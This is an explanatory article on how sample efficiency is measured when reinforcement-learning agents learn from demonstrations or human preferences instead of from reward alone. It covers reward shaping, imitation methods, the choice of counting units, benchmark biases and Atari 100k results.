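# Sample efficiency of learning from demonstrations and preferences compared with reward-based reinforcement learning

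## Background: rewards, demonstrations and preferences as training signals

Sample efficiency measures how much experience a learning method needs before it can do a task to a given standard. The term is most common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot's controller, a game-playing program, a language model) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent can also learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task, or from preferences, which are people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Advocates of demonstrations often claim that an agent can use them to reach the same standard with far less practice. Whether this is plausible depends on what information each kind of signal provides and what the agent must still learn by itself.

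### Learning by trial

Opening a door is a useful running example. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to do this. The hand must undo a latch, which has friction and a torque that keeps the door shut, and then swing the door until it touches a stopper. The door's position changes each time, and the agent gets no explicit information about the latch.

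The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles of the hand's joints and the position and orientation of the door. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a set of target positions for the joints. One action together with the environment's response makes one *environment step*, in simulation or on hardware alike. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions: a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes in a state and puts out an action or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its *horizon* is the number of decisions in it. Finally, the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

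R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting positions and whatever else is left to chance. (Textbooks call this whole set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

Rajeswaran and colleagues search for such a policy with a policy gradient method, which starts with a network full of random numbers and improves it in rounds. In each round, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of attempts, in their case 200 attempts of two seconds each. For every action in the batch, the algorithm then estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better things turned out after that action than they usually do from that state under the current policy. It changes the network so that actions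 with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so, and the next round uses the changed policy. The policy must be partly random, because an agent that always did the same thing in the same state would never discover an alternative.

Policy gradient methods normally use each batch of experience once. Other algorithms learn to predict the return that will follow each action, and train repeatedly on old experience stored in a "replay buffer". This is off-policy learning, which reuses data gathered by earlier versions of the agent or by others. Sample efficiency therefore varies among reinforcement learning algorithms, even when no expert is involved.

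### Sparse and shaped rewards

The obvious reward for the door task is 1 when the door reaches the stopper and 0 otherwise. A reward given only when the task is complete is called a *sparse reward*. It is easy to write down, and it follows Sutton and Barto's advice in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should state what the agent is to achieve but not how.

Its weakness is at the start of training. The policy gradient depends on differences between outcomes, but until the first success every attempt scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the update favours no action over another. Suppose that random movement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gripping the handle, the same chance of then turning the latch, and the same chance of then pulling the door fully open. The first success would take a billion attempts on average, or about 63 years at two seconds each.

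In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reduce the problem to an even simpler environment, a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and beyond that size a standard algorithm will never see any reward other than −1. They point out that techniques that push the agent towards unfamiliar states do not help, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore.

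The usual remedy is a *shaped reward*, which adds hand-designed rewards for partial progress. For the door, a designer might give a small reward for bringing the palm close to the handle, a larger one for turning the latch, and more for every degree the door opens. Almost every attempt then gets a different score, so learning can start at once. But somebody has to design these rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a brick-stacking robot whose makers had to balance five fairly complicated terms, and they observe that such work takes both expertise in reinforcement learning and knowledge of the particular task.

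Hints can also make a bad policy optimal. If the hand earns something whenever it moves towards the handle and loses nothing when it moves away, the best policy is to rock back and forth for ever. Something similar happened to an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, which rode in loops and collected its hint on every lap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that hints are safe if each state is assigned a number, called its potential, and the hint for moving from one state to another is the difference between their potentials. Leaving discounting aside, the hints on any round trip then add up to zero, so going in circles earns nothing and the best policy remains the best. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward apart from simple rescaling can make a worse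 policy optimal.

A shaped reward encodes a person's knowledge of how to do the task. Demonstrations also convey that knowledge, which matters when comparing the two.

### What each signal carries

Suppose an attempt to open the door takes 100 decisions. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert doing the task once, usually as pairs of situation and action. If the agent controls 24 joints, the demonstration holds 100 actions of 24 numbers each, or 2,400 numbers, all of which bear on what to do in a particular situation. A reward that comes only at the end is a single number for the whole attempt, so the agent can find out which of the 100 decisions deserved the credit only by comparing many attempts.

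One can put this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) adds that it reaches this maximum only when the agent succeeds half the time. The standard formula for the average information, with p the chance of success, is

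H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = ½ this gives 1 bit. At one success in a thousand it gives about 0.011 bits, because nearly every verdict is an expected failure, so sparse rewards provide little information per episode. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* states that, for language models, learning from worked examples supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an episode, while policy gradient methods get a roughly constant amount per episode, regardless of length.

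A *preference label* is one judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. It carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and in practice it can carry much less. They give the example of a car learning how fast its owner would like it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, which asks the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1. An accurate answer would halve the range, but no passenger could feel the difference, so the answer would be nearly random. Preferences do have the advantage that the learner can choose comparisons that target what it is still unsure about, whereas a demonstration covers what the expert happened to do. Bıyık and colleagues therefore treat the two as complementary, using demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward function and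 comparisons to refine it.

These counts are upper limits, and a learner may extract far less information, so they don't directly show the saving in practice. Much of a demonstration is redundant, since a finger that is closing at one step will probably still be closing at the next, and some of it is irrelevant, like the path of a little finger that never touches the handle. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay about language models, argues that the few bits in a final reward all concern success at the task, while most of the much larger amount of information in training on every token concerns details with no bearing on success. By the same argument, though, a reward works well on a model that is already close to competent and badly on one that must learn everything from scratch, as the hand must at the start of training.

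### Copying the expert, and drift

The most direct way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state, without any practice in the environment. Training makes the expert's action more probable but uses no measure of whether the task succeeded, so the network can improve on the expert only by accident.

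Behavioural cloning also has a characteristic failure called *drift*, covariate shift or compounding error. Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a system encounters in use resemble its training data, but a policy's own actions determine which states it encounters next. If the cloned hand closes a centimetre to the left of where the expert would have gripped, it is in a position that appears in no demonstration. The network's next action is then partly a guess, which may take the hand even further from the demonstrated positions. A self-driving van project had this problem in the 1980s because competent human drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the recordings didn't show how to get back from the edge.

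*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a cloned policy's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each attempt lasts T steps. If errors did no lasting harm, the policy would make about Tε mistakes per attempt. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to states where every later action is also wrong. The chance of having made a mistake by step t is at most tε, and adding this up over all T steps gives roughly ½T²ε, which is within the paper's bound of T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is around 5 mistakes per attempt instead of 0.1. How often real tasks come near the worst case has to be measured by experiment, and depends largely on whether the policy can recover from a mistake.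 A robot hand can let go of a handle and grip it again, but the attempt has failed if it knocks a glass off a table.

*Interactive imitation* addresses the cause of drift by letting the learner act and then having the expert say what it would have done in the situations the learner reached. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains the policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The expert must stay available throughout training and be able to name the right action for a hand caught in an awkward position.

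*Adversarial imitation* needs no further help from the expert once the demonstrations exist. The learner practises in the environment to produce behaviour that a trained classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed the original version, which trains the classifier and the policy in alternation and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output in place of a reward. A policy that strays from the expert's path gets a worse score and can learn to return to it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies these methods separately from behaviour cloning. The distinction matters for sample efficiency because behaviour cloning uses no environment steps, while adversarial imitation may use a great many.

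*Preference-based learning* replaces the written reward with one fitted to people's choices. In the version by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that account for these choices, and the agent trains by reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards while more comparisons come in. The link between rewards and choices is the formula

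P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Equal sums give even odds, and the odds grow steeply as the sums move apart, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win. The method spares people the work of writing or handing out rewards. It does not spare the agent its practice.

### Why people compare these methods

One reason is that practice on physical hardware is slow and can be dangerous. A simulated hand can fail to open a door many times without harm, and a faster computer gets through the attempts sooner. Attempts on a physical robot can't be sped up this way. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes training on physical robot hands, includes a task that gives no reward until the hand has pulled a door open, so the whole search for a first success has to happen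 in real time. Practice can also be too dangerous to allow, as it would be for a car learning to merge into traffic by moving at random. Rajeswaran and colleagues ask whether their trained policies' movements would be safe to run on a physical robot, and the question matters at least as much for an untrained policy that moves at random.

The other reason is that for many tasks nobody can write down the true reward. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and any simple formula is likely to give a high score to some behaviour that leaves the table dirty. Demonstrations avoid this problem if somebody can perform the task. Preferences don't require that ability, since a person may recognise good behaviour in a machine with many joints and a non-human shape without knowing how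 to operate it.

This second reason makes evaluation awkward, because experimenters need a task with a known reward to measure how closely a method that learns without the reward matches one that learns with it. They therefore hide the reward from the learner and use it only for evaluation.

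## Deciding what to count as a sample

Experimenters who hide the reward still have to decide what to count during training. *Planning for Sample Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2022) defines in-environment sample efficiency as the number of online interactions (environment steps) during training. This definition suits the paper's problem, because the learner sees no reward, has a fixed set of demonstrations and can't ask the expert for more. Elsewhere it gives odd results, such as rating behaviour cloning perfectly efficient because it takes no environment steps, however many demonstrations it needs and however badly it performs.

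### Seven budgets

A learning method can use up at least seven things, and a saving in one is often a cost in another.

| Budget | One unit | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | One action by the learner and the environment's response | Any method that practises |
| Expert steps | One demonstrated action | Any method with demonstrations |
| Expert queries | One answer to "what would you have done here?" | Interactive imitation |
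| Preference labels | One judgement of which of two clips is better | Preference-based learning |
| Resets to chosen states | One return of the agent to a particular situation | Methods that start practice partway through a task |
| Gradient updates | One adjustment of the network's weights | Any method that trains a network this way |
| Computing time | One hour on stated hardware | Every method |

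Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, timed five imitation methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, giving each the same 16 recorded episodes. Behaviour cloning took 17 seconds and produced the worst policy. GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method, took 214 minutes, about 750 times as long. The four methods that practised in the simulator, including GAIL, each used 500,000 environment steps. They were equal by that measure, but their running times ranged from 95 to 449 minutes. The slowest repeatedly computed a statistical distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, which required a lot of computation.

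Yin and colleagues' own method, EfficientImitate, also needs little experience but many hours of computing. On two simulated walking and running tasks, it came close to the expert's performance after about 20,000 steps, which is 80 attempts or half an hour of real movement. The full budget of 50,000 steps would be about an hour and a quarter of movement. Most of their training runs took 12 to 18 hours on a server with four graphics processors.

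Experimenters can deliberately trade more computing for less practice. An off-policy learner can train on its stored experience repeatedly, and the number of gradient updates per environment step is its *replay ratio*. In *AltNet* (2025), the standard off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic improved when the ratio rose from 1 to 8 but did much worse at 32. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) describes a regular trade-off in which a higher ratio reduces the experience needed to reach a given score but eventually increases the computing needed. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) combines experience and computing in one budget, with a coefficient for how much computing a unit of experience is worth. If a method with demonstrations makes eight updates per step and its baseline makes one, some of the saving in experience may come from the extra updates rather than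 the demonstrations.

The sample count should also reflect the expert's time. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts one expert query as equivalent to C recorded state-action pairs, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. A query counts for more because the expert has to judge a situation that the learner chose. However, an expert who takes over the controls for a few seconds may supply a series of corrections in less time than it would take to answer the same number of separate queries.

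Resets are easy to overlook because they take almost no effort in a simulator. In the door task, an agent that always starts with the latch already turned needs about a thousand random attempts to succeed for the first time, instead of a billion. On a physical robot, somebody has to put the hand and the latch in that position before every attempt.

### Frames, decisions and episodes

Even environment steps can be counted in more than one way. Many comparisons use games for the Atari 2600, a console that draws 60 frames a second. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, so they make 15 decisions a second, as *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains. A budget of 200 million frames therefore contains 50 million decisions and amounts to about 39 days of play. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes "game frames", which the console produces, from "training frames", which the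 agent sees and acts on, and warns that it is sometimes unclear which a published number refers to. Comparing one method's game frames with another's training frames introduces an error of a factor of four.

The size of a reported reduction in samples can depend heavily on whether they are counted as decisions or frames. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) trained agents on 49 Atari games for 10 million decisions and compared them with published baselines that had made 50 million, a fivefold reduction. But their set-up applied frame skipping twice, once in the emulator and once in the software around it, so each action lasted 16 frames. Their agents therefore saw 160 million frames against the baselines' 200 million, only a 1.25-fold reduction. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the comparison as "fewer decisions under coarser control, not matched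 sample efficiency".

Frames are not always a better unit than decisions, because holding an action for longer changes the learning problem. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan and Bhatt, 2021) shows that the agent loses some control but has fewer decisions to make in each game, and the shorter horizon can help learning more than the lost control hurts it. On some Atari games, agents do better when they look at the screen only once every 180 frames, or three seconds. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends taking skipped frames into account because the time scale on which an agent acts is also a choice its designers make. It is therefore sensible to report both the number of actions and how long each one lasts. Yin and colleagues do so in their list of tasks, where an action lasts two simulator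 steps for a humanoid and eight for a pole on a cart.

Episodes are a worse unit than either. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that learns a good policy early gets more experience from the same number of episodes, as Machado and colleagues point out.

With several agents, a step can also contain several actions. In the simulated football environment of *R2D-RL* (2026), one joint step includes an action by every player the learner controls, so a team of eleven would produce eleven actions per step.

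### Measuring a saving

Once the unit is settled, the natural measure is *steps to threshold*, the number of environment steps a method needs to reach a fixed score. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) gives it as a formula. If h(t) is the policy's estimated average return after t steps and τ is the threshold, then

N(τ) = the smallest t for which h(t) ≥ τ

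The estimate there comes from 50 test episodes run after every 1% of training, so N can't be more precise than 1% of training. A lucky test can also make a method cross the threshold early. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, note that t may also stand for processor time, clock time or episodes, which is another reason to state the unit.

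Two measures of saving follow:

saving ratio = N(baseline) / N(method)

steps saved per demonstration = (N(baseline) − N(method)) / number of demonstrations

The baseline here is an agent that learns from the true reward alone. If it never reaches the threshold in the time allowed, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the ratio. If the method under test never reaches it, there is no saving at that threshold. The saving per demonstration is an average, so it doesn't predict what one more demonstration would add. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a measure that instead counts how much outside knowledge, such as demonstrations, a learner needs to reach a given threshold.

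The following numbers are invented. A baseline needs 1,000,000 environment steps to reach the threshold. A method with demonstrations needs 100,000, plus 50 demonstrations of 200 steps each, or 10,000 expert steps. Let p be the price of an expert step in environment steps, and X the number of environment steps that went into training the expert. Then

saving ratio = 1,000,000 / (100,000 + 10,000p + X)

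| Costs of the method with demonstrations | Total in environment steps | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Its own practice only | 100,000 | 10 |
| Practice, and expert steps at a price of 1 | 110,000 | 9.1 |
| Practice, and expert steps at a price of 50 | 600,000 | 1.7 |
| Practice, expert steps at a price of 1, and 1,000,000 steps to train the expert | 1,110,000 | 0.9 |

The same experiment supports every figure in the last column. Counting one expert step as 50 machine steps is plausible. If a simulator runs 1,000 steps a second and a person demonstrates at 20 actions a second, an expert step takes 50 times as long as a machine step, and including the person's wages would raise the ratio further. On a physical robot, practice and demonstration run at the same speed, so the ratio is much closer to 1, and demonstrations look better for that reason alone.

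When it is unclear how many environment steps one expert step should count as, it helps to calculate the number at which the saving disappears. The method saves 900,000 environment steps and uses 10,000 expert steps (50 demonstrations of 200 steps each), so it breaks even if each expert step counts as 90 environment steps.

If an expert reached the threshold with the baseline's own algorithm, its training used at least as many samples as the baseline's, on average. Counting that training therefore pushes the ratio below 1, as with the 0.9 in the last row. Whether to count it depends on why the expert exists. Narvekar and colleagues describe the same choice in transfer learning, where an agent carries knowledge from one task to another. "Weak" transfer leaves out the earlier training, and "strong" transfer counts it. Leaving it out is reasonable for a controller that a factory already owns,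 but less reasonable when experimenters train an expert just to imitate it. Ciosek's expert trained for 2 million steps, four times as many as each of the imitators that practised.

Researchers usually defend the omission by saying that the trained expert stands in for a person. However, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared demonstrations from trained agents with demonstrations from people and concluded that the artificial ones are not a good proxy, since both the scores and the ranking of design choices depended on the source. An experiment with a machine expert can leave out X because the expert has already been trained, but the measured saving may not carry over to human demonstrations.

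### Where two learning curves cross

Papers often plot score against environment steps for both methods, and the two curves often cross. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an agent with demonstrations starts at 40% success and gains 10 percentage points per 100,000 steps, while the baseline starts at 0% and gains 20 points. The curves cross at 400,000 steps, where both agents succeed 80% of the time. Demonstrations save no steps at that success rate, so it would be wrong to report that they saved 400,000.

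The demonstrations saved no steps at the score where the curves cross, because both agents needed the same amount of practice to reach it. A saving is the horizontal distance between the curves at a fixed score. At 60% success it is 100,000 steps, since the agent with demonstrations needs 200,000 and the baseline needs 300,000. At 90%, the agent with demonstrations needs 50,000 more steps than the baseline. The largest saving is 200,000 steps, at 40% success, which the agent with demonstrations achieves before it takes a step. The crossing point is useful for choosing between the methods, because the agent with demonstrations scores higher with fewer than 400,000 steps and the agent trained on reward alone scores higher with more.

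The saving ratio on these curves also falls as the success threshold rises, from 2.5 at 50% to 1.5 at 60% and 1 at 80%, so a ratio is hard to interpret without its threshold. Orsini and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by averaging the results of ten tests spread over training, which approximates the area under the learning curve. Faster learning raises this average, but the average cannot be converted into a number of steps saved.

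### Paying for the reward

The sample counts so far leave out the work of obtaining the baseline's reward. Someone has to design the reward and, on a physical robot, measure it, which can require extra equipment such as a sensor to detect how far a door has opened, something a simulator can report directly. Design can take many attempts. *Regularized Soft Actor-Critic for Behavior Transfer Learning* (2022) aimed to make a video-game agent complete a task in the style of a demonstration. It fixed the task reward at 1 and tried eleven sizes of bonus for imitating the demonstration, only one of which produced the desired behaviour. If the baseline in the invented example had needed eleven full runs to get its reward right, it would have used 11 million steps, and the ratio would have been 100 instead of 9.1.

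Imitation experiments often make hidden use of the reward too. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, that experimenters choose by training many agents and keeping the best. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) observe in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that imitation researchers commonly pick the best agent by its true reward, which imitation is supposed to do without. If that reward were available, they could train on it directly.

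Hussenot and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by true reward by training more than 10,000 agents and simulating practitioners who each try 25 settings. When the practitioners selected by true reward and could also stop training at the best moment, nearly every method matched the expert. Some clearly beat it, which a method that only copies should not do, and the researchers attributed this to the selection. On tasks with a robot hand, including opening a door, each algorithm scored much lower when the practitioners had to select without the reward. The best substitute was to compare the states an agent visits with those in the demonstrations. Practitioners who used it to choose both the algorithm and its settings still did about as well as the expert. Tuning by true reward therefore exaggerates what an algorithm can do, although a careful user can often get good results without it.

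Searching for good settings also takes interaction with the environment. The methods that interacted with the environment took a million steps per run, so trying 25 settings takes 25 million steps, and a paper that reports only the best run leaves out 24 million of them. A fair comparison either includes the search steps for both kinds of method or excludes them for both.

Some researchers disclose their use of the true reward. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) reports results both with and without using it to decide when to stop training. Without it, the adversarial methods' scores varied widely. Researchers still tune with the true reward, however. In *SynIL* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, they tuned one parameter by hand to get the highest correlation with it.

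On physical robots, even choosing among saved versions of a single policy requires running each one many times. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks the versions without running them, by comparing their predicted actions with those in successful recordings kept out of training. In simulated tests, its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with actual success, whereas ranking by the usual squared error had a correlation of −0.22, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *RACE* tolerates larger errors where the recorded actions vary, and after a serious error it gives less weight to the rest of the recording, since the robot would no longer be in those states.

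This saves robot time, but in those tests it required ten successful recordings that the learner could not train on. In the invented example, ten more demonstrations would add 2,000 expert steps. If each expert step counts as 50 practice steps, that equals all of the learner's practice.

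## Choosing the benchmark and the reward-trained baseline

A baseline that learns slowly raises the saving ratio just as much as a method that learns quickly. The baseline's speed depends on the task and on how recent the baseline is, because reward-trained agents now need far less practice than they did a decade ago.

### The benchmarks

Most comparisons use simulated tasks from a few families. In the table, a *dense* reward is one that gives the agent some feedback at nearly every step.

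| Benchmark | Typical tasks | Reward | Decisions per attempt | Usual expert | Usual budget (environment steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Play a console game from the screen | Dense in most games, sparse in some | Hundreds to thousands | People or trained agents | 50 million, or 100,000 in the low-data version |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Make a simulated body hop or run | Dense | Up to 1,000, fewer if it falls | Trained agents | About 1 million |
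| DeepMind Control Suite | Balance a pole, reach a target, walk | Mostly dense | Up to 1,000, no early end | Trained agents | 50,000 to 1 million |
| HumanoidBench | Walk, sit or handle objects as a humanoid robot | Dense | Up to about 1,000, often with an early end | Seldom any | 1 million |
| Adroit hand | Open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen | Sparse and shaped versions | Up to 200 | People | No standard |
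| robomimic | Lift a cube, fit a nut on a peg | Sparse | A few hundred | People | Often none, since it mainly tests learning from recordings |
| ManiSkill | Push, pick up or stack cubes | Sparse and shaped versions | 50 or more | Trained agents or planning programs | About 1 million |

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and "MuJoCo locomotion" usually means a few simulated bodies such as Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The DeepMind Control Suite runs on the same simulator but varies much more in difficulty. According to *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026), its states range from 3 to 223 numbers and its actions from 1 to 38. Adroit is the 24-joint hand from the door example, and its demonstrations come from people moving a virtual hand.

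The number of demonstrations depends partly on their source. robomimic offers 200 recordings per task from one skilled operator. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) used 5,000 to 10,000 per ManiSkill task, which few people would be willing to record. It took them from the stored experience of an agent that had trained for over a million steps, keeping only attempts that earned at least 90% of the agent's best return.

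The choice of benchmark also strongly affects the result. A trained agent can supply demonstrations only for a task that reward-based learning can already solve, so benchmarks with machine experts favor the baseline. Human recordings are most common in manipulation with sparse rewards, where the baseline may never succeed. Bhatt and colleagues left out one combination of task and robot, stacking cubes with an xArm6, because their baseline had learned nothing useful after a million steps. This was a practical choice, because they measured percentage improvement over the baseline, which makes little sense when the baseline scores close to zero, but demonstrations may help most in such cases.

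Atari has a similar bias. Its low-data version, Atari 100k, uses 26 games that Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. Atari 100k is therefore poorly suited to measuring the benefit of an expert who shows the agent where a hidden reward is.

### Putting scores on one scale

A point in Breakout is not worth the same as a point in Pong, so researchers rescale each score before averaging:

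normalised score = (score − random score) / (reference score − random score)

A score of 0 then means no better than random play, and 1 means as good as the reference. For Atari, the reference is usually a professional games tester with about two hours of practice. For imitation, it is normally the expert. For locomotion, it may be a score that earlier researchers treated as optimal, such as the 3,226 points for Hopper in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

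*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human reference. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 400.1 points for its agent, which is a human-normalized score of (400.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 13.8. In Private Eye, the same agent's 99.8 points against a human's 69,571 give a normalized score of 0.001. Its normalized scores in Breakout and Demon Attack (12.4) would be enough for a mean of 1.0 over all 26 games even if it played the other 24 at random. It scored below the human reference on 11 games.

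A mean of 1 is therefore a weak standard for "human level". The median is less sensitive to a few huge scores, but it ignores how high or low the scores in other games are. Many recent papers use the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which pools the runs from all games, drops the best and worst quarters, and averages the rest. Dropping the worst quarter can hide failures, however. The *Benchmark Summary* for the software library imitation gives the adversarial method AIRL a mean of 0.79 and an IQM of 0.92 over five locomotion tasks, although AIRL reached only 0.46 on one of them, Walker2d. A complementary measure, the *optimality gap*, averages the amount by which runs fall short of 1, so a very high score in Breakout can't make up for failure in Private Eye.

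The choice of reference score also matters. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC, an Atari agent, averaged over 11,000% of the ordinary human score, but 77% when measured against human world records with extreme scores capped.

### When the end of an episode gives away the goal

In Gym's version of Hopper, an attempt ends as soon as the robot falls over. Suppose an agent has no demonstrations and gets a constant reward c at every step, which tells it nothing about the task. Its return over an attempt of T steps is

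c + γc + γ²c + … = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

If c is positive, this grows with T, so the agent learns to stay upright. The true reward in Hopper includes about one point for each step the robot stays up. An agent that just stands for 1,000 steps therefore earns about 1,000 points, or 0.31 on the normalised scale, without any information about hopping forward.

Imitation methods can benefit by accident from the sign of their reward. In adversarial imitation, the classifier outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more expert-like the behaviour looks. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive and so encourages survival. Another is log D, which is always negative and so encourages the agent to end the attempt quickly. That helps if attempts end on success, as when a door opens, and hurts if they end on a fall. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at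 Deep Imitation Learning*, note that a constant reward can outperform these learned rewards when its sign suits the task. For two of their methods, they used log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

The seals environments, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, remove the leak by giving every attempt the same length. A constant reward then favours no policy, and a robot that falls has to spend the rest of the attempt on the floor. The DeepMind Control Suite also uses fixed lengths. Scores from fixed-length and variable-length environments aren't comparable, however. Behaviour cloning matches the expert on the seals version of Hopper with about 204 points, far below the 3,226 that serves as the reference for the Gym version.

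If a task's episodes can end early, a good imitation score should be compared with the score of an agent trained on a constant reward. The termination rule accounts for that agent's score, so only the improvement over it can be attributed to the demonstrations.

### From 50 million steps to 100,000

DQN (Deep Q-Network), which made Atari a standard benchmark in 2015, trained on each game for 200 million frames, or 50 million steps. Researchers still use this training budget, which *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) calls widely recognised. Atari 100k allows 100,000 steps, 1/500 as many, or 111 minutes of play. It also omits "sticky actions", which make the console repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

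Wang and colleagues collect the scores of successive agents on it:

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

None of these agents uses demonstrations. BBF has a higher mean score than the original EfficientZero but a lower median score, so their ranking depends on the choice of average.

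*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF and tested it on all 55 standard games with sticky actions. After 100,000 steps, BBF roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data. (The paper also compares two hours of play for BBF with 256 hours for DQN, a ratio of only 128, which would make sense if DQN had nearly stopped improving by then.) BBF needed at most a sixteenth as many steps as DQN or its successors Rainbow and IQN to reach human level on the 26 games, measured by IQM.

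Results from 2025 and 2026 have mostly refined this picture. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports a mean of 1.34 for its own agent and still names EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging the predictions of five BBF networks, which took about eight times the compute. Their BBF made two updates per step to save compute, while the original made eight and reached an IQM above 1.

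A larger change may come from agents that write programs. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write a short Python program to play a game, then revise it based on the result. In Flappy Bird, this produced a controller that survived the full test after 21,419 steps, while PPO, a standard policy gradient method, needed about 2 million. The programs used fewer than 60,000 steps on most of six Atari games, and on three of them they outscored PPO trained for 20 million steps. The language model received no demonstrations, but it was given a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and its training text probably included plenty about how to play Pong, so it is hard to say that the agent learned from reward alone. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) goes further and gives a coding agent the environment's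 source code, so a count of environment steps leaves out most of the information the agent receives.

In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques, progress has varied by task. Wang and colleagues compared their agent, EfficientZero V2, with soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018. With 100,000 steps to learn to stand on one leg, SAC scored 4 out of 1,000 and EfficientZero V2 scored 795. On the easy task of balancing a pole, SAC scored 998 and EfficientZero V2 scored 947. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent, also without demonstrations, improved sample efficiency by over 50% relative to the strongest competitor on the suite's much harder humanoid running task. On HumanoidBench, it solved 8 of 14 tasks, while two other strong agents, BRO and SimbaV2, solved 4 and 5.

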